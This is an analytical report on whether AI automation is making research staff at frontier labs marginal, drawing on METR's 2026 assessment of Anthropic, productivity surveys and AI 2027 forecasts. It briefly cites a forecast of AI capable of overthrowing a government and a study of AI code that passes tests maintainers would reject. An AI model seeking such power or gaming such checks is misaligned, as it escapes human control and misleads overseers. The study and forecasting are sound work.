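Scarce compute affects both whether staff are marginal and whether AI research will keep accelerating, but these are separate questions. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, reduces the second question to r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research effort since the field began) doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so better software also leads to more research.

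If r is 1.5, doubling the cumulative research input makes software 2.8 times as good, which gives the lab 2.8 times the AI labour. The next doubling requires twice as much new research but takes only 71% as long, so progress accelerates without any new chips. If r is 0.7, AI labour grows only 1.6-fold while the work doubles, so each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. Progress accelerates in this way only if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson judge from past improvements in algorithms that it probably is, but they list the fixed number of chips for experiments and the time needed to train each new model as two major obstacles.

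In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, the condition for explosive progress depends on how well labour can replace compute. If it can do so easily, their condition is the same as Davidson's. In the Cobb-Douglas case the condition is stricter, because labour is only part of what research needs. If labour and compute are complements, extra AI labour eventually stops helping. Progress can then explode only if new ideas make further ideas so much easier to find that even a fixed human staff would have caused an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

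Their equations also show why staff could become marginal without an explosion. AI labour adds to human labour, so as better algorithms let the lab run more copies, the human share of the total becomes negligible, whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how close labs are to self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities grow faster and faster without more staff or chips. They calculate that this requires one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

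The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's employees reported working about four times as fast with AI in spring 2026, and the index had risen by 16 points since coding agents appeared in early 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Even that is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate their own speedup and because research speeds up less than the staff do. But the gain per point appears to be growing. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham write that the evidence for the bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

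A lab above the 15% threshold could still depend on a few people for tasks that AI can't do. Staff could also be marginal at a lab at 5% if AI can do every task and the supply of chips limits the lab's research.

### Erdil's case, and what better researchers can do

Ege Erdil has argued for years that compute and data limit AI progress more than research labour does. Erdil worked at Epoch AI before starting Mechanize, which Patel described in his introduction to a 2025 interview as a company dedicated to automating all work. On this view, AI researchers would quickly run out of compute for experiments, so a lab that automated its research would not suddenly race ahead.

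According to a 2025 Epoch AI post that Forethought quotes at length, research needs both ideas and experiments, and if these are complements, any acceleration lasts only until the lab runs short of compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so it uses the one between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which is about 0.7. Forethought calculates that with this figure (ρ = −0.4) and equal weights, unlimited AI labour could make software progress at most six times as fast.

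Data could be a separate limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 essay by Erdil and two co-authors for the possibility that a lack of high-quality data will hold back AI capabilities, regardless of progress in algorithms. They also cite the contrary view that most algorithmic improvements let models learn more from the same data. Finally, some algorithms help only in larger models. A lab with a stock of such algorithms would have to wait for more chips to benefit from them, and losing researchers during that wait would do less damage.

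If Erdil is right about compute, staff could become marginal at a modest speedup. With an elasticity of about 0.7 and AI that can do every task, this would happen once AI supplies about three times as much labour as the staff. Research would then be 1.8 times as fast as without AI, compared with 2.3 times in the Cobb-Douglas case.

Forethought's main reply is that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Most of the economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas AI could increase research labour thousands of times over. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter ones. Better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips, whereas washing machines don't make the factory that produces them more efficient. The number of experiments the world could run near the size of the largest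 models has also fallen over the past decade, apparently without slowing progress in algorithms.

Better researchers can also get more out of each experiment by choosing a more informative test, stopping a hopeless run early or getting the same answer from a smaller model. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee. Their median estimate was six times. Forethought's calculation from the manufacturing figure limits the speedup to six times even with unlimited labour, so either the researchers were too optimistic or the limit is too low. Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which would raise the limit to at least 32 times. Even so, it gives only a 10% to 40% chance that AI could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

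This reply to Erdil also weakens the idea that a lab short of chips can easily spare its people. A lab's researchers might propose 5,000 experiments a week when its chips can run only 1,000. If four fifths of the researchers left, the rest would propose 1,000. The chips would be as busy as before, but the lab could no longer pick the best fifth of its ideas. The average experiment would be worth about 40% less, assuming that experiments vary in value as much as researchers vary in taste in the AI Futures Model, and that the lab had been able to recognise the best ones. An α of about one third gives the same loss. AI could prevent this loss by supplying the missing 4,000 proposals, provided they were as good as the ones people used to make.

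## What measurements inside the labs showed in 2026

All of these models need an estimate of how much AI already speeds up a lab. For years forecasters had to base that estimate mostly on public benchmarks and employees' impressions. In the autumn of 2026 METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal records, and OpenAI published its own figures.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment from the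 labs, though they give it access and free use of their models.

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The earlier period starts in March 2024. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
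| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, but 1.3 or 3 times would be no surprise |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score and not the choice of models, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of test questions varies, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR gave two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other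 developers do.

Unreleased models made a large difference to the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that, with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The internal models that followed make a lasting change in that rate more likely. METR saw their scores but did not test the models itself. The comparison may also overstate the past year's speedup, because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

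METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A change in training methods could also have contributed. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But reasoning models first came out during METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone can't easily explain a speedup that began a year later.

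Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a forecaster would need to work out how much the lab depends on its staff. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR had not reached a conclusion about that split, but a shift towards capabilities could have sped up progress without any help from AI.

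### Has Anthropic passed its own threshold?

The assessment's result came close to the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which requires a doubling of the pace with automation as a plausible major cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic was more cautious in the prospectus for its share sale, writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

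The company's earlier statements were less consistent. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

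The size of the acceleration depends heavily on the baseline. METR compared the past year with the average pace of the previous 19 months, while the policy's baseline is the best extended rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's average, a 1.9-fold acceleration would shrink to 1.6-fold. Given these data, Anthropic could be on either side of the policy's threshold, and the evidence that might settle the question is confidential.

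### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If Anthropic's overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up its researchers by much more than a factor of 2. Cotra works out how much more in three steps.

The first step separates software from training compute. Since training compute did not grow faster than before, all the extra progress had to come from better software. To double the total rate of progress, software must now improve three times as fast if it and compute used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if software used to contribute two thirds. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 times reasonable, then widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share in it are uncertain.

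The second step converts software progress into the labour needed to produce it. With a labour exponent of ½, a lab needs four times the labour to double its software progress and nine times to triple it. The third step, which allows for easy ideas running out sooner, brings the uplift needed today to perhaps 10. Cotra uses an uplift of 10 to mean that researchers get ten days' work done in a day. This is a larger gain than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

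Each step rests on assumptions that could be wrong, starting with the index. A doubling of the points gained per year may not mean that effective compute is growing twice as fast. Training aimed at coding and mathematics could raise scores on well-specified tasks without improving models as much at everything else. More models are also getting nearly everything right on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes recent scores harder to compare.

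The table below is based on METR's estimates of the acceleration and on the assumptions that AI accounts for 80% of it and that software and compute previously contributed equally. It leaves out Cotra's third step.

| Progress speedup | Software speedup due to AI | Labour uplift if α = 0.7 | If α = 0.5 | If α = 0.35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
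| 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 13 |
| 2.9 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 16 | 54 |

So the same assessment is compatible with an uplift barely above 1 and with one above 50. The highest figure seems more a reason to doubt the combination of a low labour exponent and a large acceleration than a discovery about Anthropic. The two are hard to reconcile unless AI has improved the researchers' choices as well as their speed.

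Cotra's third step may be too small. Kwa's model for METR offers one check, because its parameter β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year and then improved 2.5 times as fast for six months, algorithms would be 2.3 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. With a labour exponent of ½, keeping up that pace would take about 10 times the labour if β is 0.3, 14 times if it is 0.5, and 32 times if it is 1. Cotra's figure of 10 therefore fits the low end of Kwa's range for β.

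Faster hiring, by contrast, would lower the estimate of AI's contribution. The calculation assumes that the staff grew at about the usual rate. If Anthropic had ended up with twice as many researchers as that trend implies, AI would have to supply only half as much uplift, and the central estimate in the table would drop from 6 to 3. One employee's remark that hiring was the biggest factor is only one opinion, but people at Anthropic who agree with it would presumably expect a mass departure to slow research.

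### What staff say about their own speed

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October, which is close to Cotra's figure. If software and compute again contribute equally, reversing Cotra's first two steps converts that uplift into a software speedup of 3.5 and a progress speedup of 2.2, near METR's estimate. But METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence.

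Self-reports have risen very quickly:

| Who reported | When | Reported gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic | Late 2025 | Median 2 times, mean above 3 |
| Anthropic employees | Spring 2026 | About 4 times |
| Participants in a METR survey | Early 2026 | Median 3 times in speed, 1.4 to 2 times in value |
| Anthropic employees, in Slack polls | October 2026 | About 12 times |

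Readers doubted the earlier figures too. On the forum LessWrong, wunan drew attention to the first row but suspected that it was inflated. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explained that the spring figure would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its staff use AI and having them work four times as fast without it, including at thinking and in meetings. Greenblatt considered this very unlikely. But according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's main estimate is well above that.

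People can work much faster without producing much more of value. A researcher may use the time saved to make a nicer chart or try an unpromising idea. METR (2026) asked about both speed and value in its survey, so its row has two figures. If the Slack figure of 12 overstates the gain in value by the same proportion, the actual gain is about 6 to 8 times.

Some people also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. The tasks took about 20% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The early-2025 tools are long out of date, but the developers' misjudgment of their own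 speed is harder to dismiss.

A second METR trial may have underestimated the average gain from AI because the developers who gain most may have stayed away. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more of them. It also could not reliably measure the time spent on a task by someone running several agents at once. Experiments that were good enough for early 2025 may therefore give figures that are too low for a lab in late 2026, while polls still give figures that are too high.

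METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. A Slack poll is even less formal, and colleagues can normally see who has reacted and how.

The eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge each day is a more objective check than the polls, although Anthropic warns that it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the Cobb-Douglas form holds, eight times the code implies an uplift of 8^½, or 2.83. That assumes the new code is as useful as the old and that AI helps only with code. An uplift of 2.83 corresponds to a progress speedup of about 1.3, well below METR's 1.9. The two estimates don't contradict each other, since the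 code figure is from the spring and staff had stronger models by October. AI might also be helping a good deal with analysis and planning. But somebody who trusts the code figure more than the polls should probably put the uplift below 10.

### What AI finishes without people

All these figures describe people working with AI. METR's assessment also considered AI working alone, and found that it could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers did describe "signs of life", which suggested to them that such contributions could come soon. The finding that AI could not yet do this work alone matters more than the doubling of the pace for estimating the effect of a mass departure. If the finding is right, Anthropic would have lost far more than 10% of its research pace had all its researchers left in October.

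In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, dated 18 November, OpenAI estimated that when researchers gave its agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them without human help. Success varied widely with the type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, but failed at about three quarters of tasks writing inference code, which runs a finished model. Inference code matters to research because a lab uses it whenever a model generates answers during training or an agent does any work.

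A success rate of 46% does not mean that the lab would keep 46% of its pace without people. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and presumably kept many that they expected agents to get wrong. They also described the tasks and decided what to do with the results. Research also consists of long chains of tasks. If a project needs five tasks in a row to succeed, agents with a 46% success rate on each task complete the project 2% of the time, and agents with a 79% success rate complete it 31% of the time. These figures are too pessimistic for work that is easy to check, because agents that notice a failure can try again. They are more realistic when a mistake goes unnoticed until much later.

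The results also depend on how success is judged. In its September analysis, OpenAI had an AI system classify which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Automatic checks can differ widely from human judgment. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests on a well-known coding benchmark.

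OpenAI also sorted its agents' output in September by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Very little of it was high-level planning. That could mean agents are bad at planning or that researchers like to do it themselves, and there is no way to tell which from the data. Planning also takes fewer words than code, so it might be a small share of the output even if an agent made all the decisions.

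The same analysis reports that several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, and that attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting. One team stopped holding sessions so that it could improve other systems. As far as OpenAI knew, the questions had not moved to another human help channel. If that is right, those staff were already close to marginal for one part of their job. But they went on to other work, which the lab would lose if they left.

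Anthropic has a chart of how far it has automated its own research. Benjamin Todd extended the trend in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, and projected that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027. A chart like this could show more about when people drop out of the research process than an uplift figure could, if it separated tasks that AI does alone from tasks where a person still checks the result. That check may take only a minute a day and still be the one step the lab can't do without. Extending the trend assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones were.

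METR's tests of public models give some reason to doubt that. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update to METR's time-horizon work with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though that matters little to a lab's pace. Writing evaluations matters a lot, and OpenAI lists it among the steps where one failure can hold up the whole research process.

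### A randomised test of people with AI

METR has also tried to work around developers' refusal to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot, randomly assigned each participant an AI model. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

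This design avoids several weaknesses of the earlier trials. Nobody has to give up AI, everyone does the same task, and the script's running time is a better measure than people's impressions. But the 1.8 is the gain from one model to a later one, so it isn't comparable with the 12 from the Slack polls, which is the gain over having no AI. It also doesn't measure how much the work depends on people, because someone directed the work in both groups.

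To test whether people are marginal, the useful comparison is between a person with Fable 5 and Fable 5 alone. This needs a different measure from the pilot's, by which a run without people would look infinitely fast because it uses no human time. Both groups should get the same chips and the same wall-clock time, and the researchers should compare the final scripts. If AI alone did as well, people would be marginal on this task. If it quickly found the obvious improvements and then got stuck, the person's contribution would show up late, and a short trial could miss it. Even a tie would apply only to a task that somebody had already chosen and that a computer can score.

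### What pay and hiring reveal

Labs still hire researchers and offer the best ones hundreds of millions of dollars, which would seem strange if researchers were already dispensable. The pay is evidence that particular people still add something, but much weaker evidence that the staff as a whole is far from marginal.

Very high pay is compatible with staff who make little difference to a frontier lab's pace, and more so the more the lab spends on chips, because even a small share of its progress is then worth a great deal. If a lab spent $40 billion a year on research, mostly on chips, and would lose only 8% of its pace if all 1,000 of its researchers left, they would be marginal by the 10% cut-off. But if the lab valued its progress at what it spends, that 8% would be worth $3.2 billion a year, or $3.2 million per researcher. One person who made the whole lab 0.5% faster would be worth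 $200 million a year.

Labs may also keep hiring to keep people from joining rivals, to have staff who supervise AI and keep it safe, or because they expect the bottleneck to move somewhere that people are useful. Layoffs would be just as hard to interpret, because a lab that runs short of money may dismiss people it needs. It would be more informative if a lab with plenty of money stopped trying to keep researchers who had offers from competitors.

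### The missing test

No lab has published the most direct test, which would be to remove most of the people from some research teams and see how the teams' work changes. A lab could pair similar teams and, in one randomly chosen team from each pair, move nine out of ten people to unrelated work for three months. The agents would keep their chips and budget, and the people who had left would not be allowed to answer questions. Researchers who didn't know which team had produced which result would then judge what each had achieved, and the lab would try the best methods on a larger model.

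The lab would need to vary who stays. Because researchers differ in research taste, removing people at random, removing only the most senior and removing everyone would test different things. The lab should also record results every month to separate the effect of the first weeks from the lasting effect.

A small trial could not establish whether staff meet a 10% cut-off. If the standard deviation of teams' output is half the average, a lab would need about 390 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% loss at the usual significance level. No lab has that many teams. Detecting a 70% loss would take only about eight teams per group. A small trial could therefore distinguish a lab that would nearly stop from one that would carry on much as before, which is the difference people care about for most purposes.

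A harder problem is that testing one team at a time would underestimate the harm from losing everyone, although it might fairly measure the harm from losing one department. Agents in a team without human staff could still copy methods from other teams, use tools that other people maintain and follow priorities that managers set for the whole company. If everyone left, the agents would have none of these.

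On 7 August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons. The following week, according to OpenAI, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers switched to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. The episode shows how quickly people can find another use for idle chips, but not whether the replacement work was equally valuable, or whether agents would have reorganised the research as well as the researchers did if OpenAI had withdrawn the people instead of the model.

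## When the forecasts say it happens

No lab has run such a test, so anyone who wants a date has to infer it from forecasts, and most of these are about some other milestone. The main exception is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that follows an imaginary leading lab, OpenBrain, month by month and describes what its researchers still do as AI takes over their work.

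### A lab whose researchers fall idle

The scenario counts speedups in algorithmic progress, so they are software speedups.

| Month of 2027 | OpenBrain's AI | Software speedup | What the researchers do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Nearly as good as the best research engineers | 3 | Each manages a team of agents |
| March | Superhuman coder (SC) | 4 | Engineers stay on to manage the agents |
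| June | 250,000 copies, working largely by themselves | 10 | Most can't usefully contribute |
| August | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 25 | AI dominates the research |
| September | 300,000 copies of a better model, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person | 50 | People can barely follow the work |

A superintelligent AI researcher follows in November and artificial superintelligence in December. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated speedups of 250x and 2,000x for these two stages. They estimated 5x for the superhuman coder, slightly above the scenario's 4x.

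In *AI 2027*, staff become marginal in stages. In March OpenBrain's AI has the coding capacity of 50,000 excellent engineers working at 30 times normal speed, but the company keeps its human engineers because AI still lacks research taste and somebody has to direct the agents. In May the government requires security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect politics and staff who sympathise with AI safety. *AI 2027* describes the loss as "only somewhat costly" because so much of the work is automated. This is the closest the scenario comes to a mass departure, though it gives no headcount. A lab that chose whom to lose by nationality could easily lose some of its best researchers.

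By June, "most of the humans at OpenBrain can't usefully contribute anymore." Some of them do harm by micromanaging their agents. The best researchers still contribute, because AI has not fully learned their taste and planning. But when they suggest an experiment, AI often replies that it tested the idea thoroughly three weeks ago and found it unpromising. These researchers work long hours in shifts to keep up, knowing that their labour will matter for only a few more months.

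*AI 2027* adds in a note on the same month (printed inside the June chapter in the forum version) that research would slow by 50% if OpenBrain removed all its human researchers. This slowdown and the claim that most of the staff can't contribute can both be true if a small group supplies nearly all of the human contribution. OpenBrain could then lose most of its researchers in June and keep nearly the same pace, if the best ones stayed.

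The 50% figure also shows that a company can reach a replacement milestone while its staff are still far from marginal. OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times as fast with staff and AI together as they would without AI, and would improve five times as fast with AI alone. The company should therefore much prefer losing its people to losing its AI, because losing the AI would cut the pace by 90%, while losing the people would cut it by half. If larger training runs supplied half of all progress before AI sped up the algorithms, and continue at their normal rate, losing the people would cut overall progress by about 45%, from 5.5 times the pre-AI pace to 3 times. That drop exceeds both the 10% cut-off for marginal staff and Cotra's looser 25%.

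*AI 2027* puts the point at which most staff are marginal in June 2027, between the SC and the SAR. It doesn't give a month for the whole staff, but its speedups allow a rough estimate of August or September. In June the researchers add as much as five labs without AI would. If they kept adding that amount, their contribution would be a fifth of the pace in August and a tenth in September. If they instead added a constant percentage until AI matched the best of them, their contribution would end when the SAR arrives in August.

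### A fast scenario rather than a median one

*AI 2027* added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence in its forecasts, and that the medians were later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot when a forecast has a long tail. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and no other year more than 15%, may still think the event will probably come after 2029.

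At publication, their medians for the superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by co-author Scott Alexander, reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the period when AI rapidly improves itself) moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They left the scenario in 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast outcome, which means there is about a one-in-five chance that things go at least that fast.

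The gap between the SC and the SAR matters as much as the dates, because the best researchers still matter during it but coders no longer do. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gave a median gap of about four months, with a 10% chance of more than 11 months. Four forecasters they consulted from FutureSearch gave a median of nearly seven months, with a 10% chance of more than about two years. On any of these estimates, a researcher's threat to resign would not carry much weight for long after AI took over all the coding.

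### Longer in December, shorter in April

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model and pushed back its date for full coding automation by three to five years. The old model's medians were 2027 to 2028, and the new model gave 2032. The change came more from new equations, in which AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated, than from new evidence.

The forecasters combined the model's output with their own judgment. Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030, which Lifland then moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Lifland also put a 40% chance on superintelligence taking more than three years to arrive after the Automated Coder (AC). In that case, people could remain essential to a lab for years after AI had taken over its coding. Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the model but kept an intuition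 that the AC could not be more than five years away, because agents had improved so much at coding in the past year.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the takeoff that *AI 2027* spreads over 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and the month in which most of OpenBrain's staff fall idle would move from June 2027 to about August 2028. A preliminary July update raised the pace to 75%, which would put that month in March 2028. In August the project estimated 70% to 90%, which would put it between September 2027 and May 2028. These dates don't account for slower growth in hiring and chip supply, which Lifland and Kokotajlo warned was likely in later years.

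By April 2026 the dates were moving earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cited faster growth in METR's time horizons, which Kokotajlo now expected to double every four months rather than five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80%-reliability time horizon an AC would need from three years to one.

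| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's AC median | Lifland's | Halstead's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the April update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The August medians come with very wide ranges. Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave a 10% chance that the AC would arrive before January 2027, and Lifland gave the same chance for arrival before June 2027. Each also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030 (Kokotajlo), January 2050 (Halstead) or October 2070 (Lifland). They agree much more about how soon coding could be automated than about how long it could take.

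None of these dates marks when human researchers become marginal. In August Kokotajlo put even odds on a SAR arriving before 2029, roughly a year after the AC median. If both medians are right, a lab would spend most of 2028 where OpenBrain was between March and August 2027, with AI doing the coding and a shrinking group of people still improving the lab's choice of research.

### November: a SAR in 2027

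METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled changed the forecast within a week. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a SAR to arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which could do essentially all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Because a SAR must also qualify as an AC, Lifland's expected date for the AC had moved in less than three months from January 2030 to 2027 at the latest.

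They called METR's report the largest single influence. After removing the part of the acceleration that METR did not attribute to AI, they concluded that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Several separate extrapolations then gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028.

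When a noisy measurement finds something that a forecast gave a 4% chance, either the forecast or the measurement may be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of only 1.3. If AI accounts for 80% of that, AI's part would be about 1.24, which is within what Greenblatt had expected for 2026 before the report. The forecasters mostly took METR's central estimate at face value, and their dates depend on that choice being right.

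They also wrote that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That puts the speedup in November 2026 at the scenario's level for April 2027, when OpenBrain has had a superhuman coder for a month. No real lab has reported one, and that November OpenAI's agents were still failing at about three quarters of the tasks that involved writing inference code. The scenario ties each speedup to an ability, but here the speedup seems to have arrived before the ability that was supposed to cause it. Whether staff are marginal depends on the ability, so the five-month lead alone doesn't justify moving the scenario's idle staff from June 2027 to January. Faster progress should still bring the missing abilities sooner, as the forecasters expect.

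The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the August one was similarly conditional on labs going as fast as is technically feasible. Both forecast what labs could do, so an estimate of what will happen also has to include the chance that labs or governments choose to slow down. If a SAR in 2027 has a 60% chance without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past the end of the year, the overall chance is 42%. Lifland and colleagues themselves urge an industry-wide pause, which would make their forecast's condition false. If lab staff manage to slow the research while the lab still needs them, they also postpone the date when it stops needing them.

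### Other people who expect it soon

Four days before that forecast, Cotra had drawn an even faster timeline from METR's report. If acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, or by about November 2027. The reasoning is that a lab whose researchers already do ten days' work in one will use the extra work to build better AI, which will speed them up further. Cotra attaches no probability to this date, and acceleration may not compound, since ideas get harder to find and experiments still have to wait for chips.

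Benjamin Todd reaches a similar date by a different method, extrapolating Anthropic's automation chart. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he projects that Claude will take the lead in internal research in mid-2027 and that the company will be "plausibly near full automation" by the end of that year. Near-full automation may not make staff marginal, because if even a few tasks still needed people, the research could stop without them.

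Two people who study the subject now expect faster progress than before, but neither gives a date for when staff become marginal. Davidson writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that full automation of AI research is nearer than he had thought, because AI speeds up research more than he expected and is improving faster. He also raised his probability that progress will keep accelerating after full automation, though this was a smaller update. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Dwarkesh Patel's summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. A lab with such an AI would hardly need its researchers, so his estimate implies at least the same chance that they become marginal by about November 2027.

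At the start of 2026, Patel, who hosts the podcast, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Patel expects it to at least match the best experts in every field by 2030, because automated research would fit a great deal of progress into a single year. AI's rapid progress in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, persuaded Patel. The argument is weaker for deciding which problems should get the chips, and a lab could still need people for that after AI had surpassed them at the rest of the work.

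Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts most of this evidence but still puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Without a slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR had appeared by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz is cautious because the data are noisy and small errors in the rate of acceleration produce large errors in the date. Mowshowitz also thinks other people's forecasts jumped more because they had been slow to update than because AI had changed. OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing this pace for months, and forecasters who needed METR to confirm it should have moved earlier.

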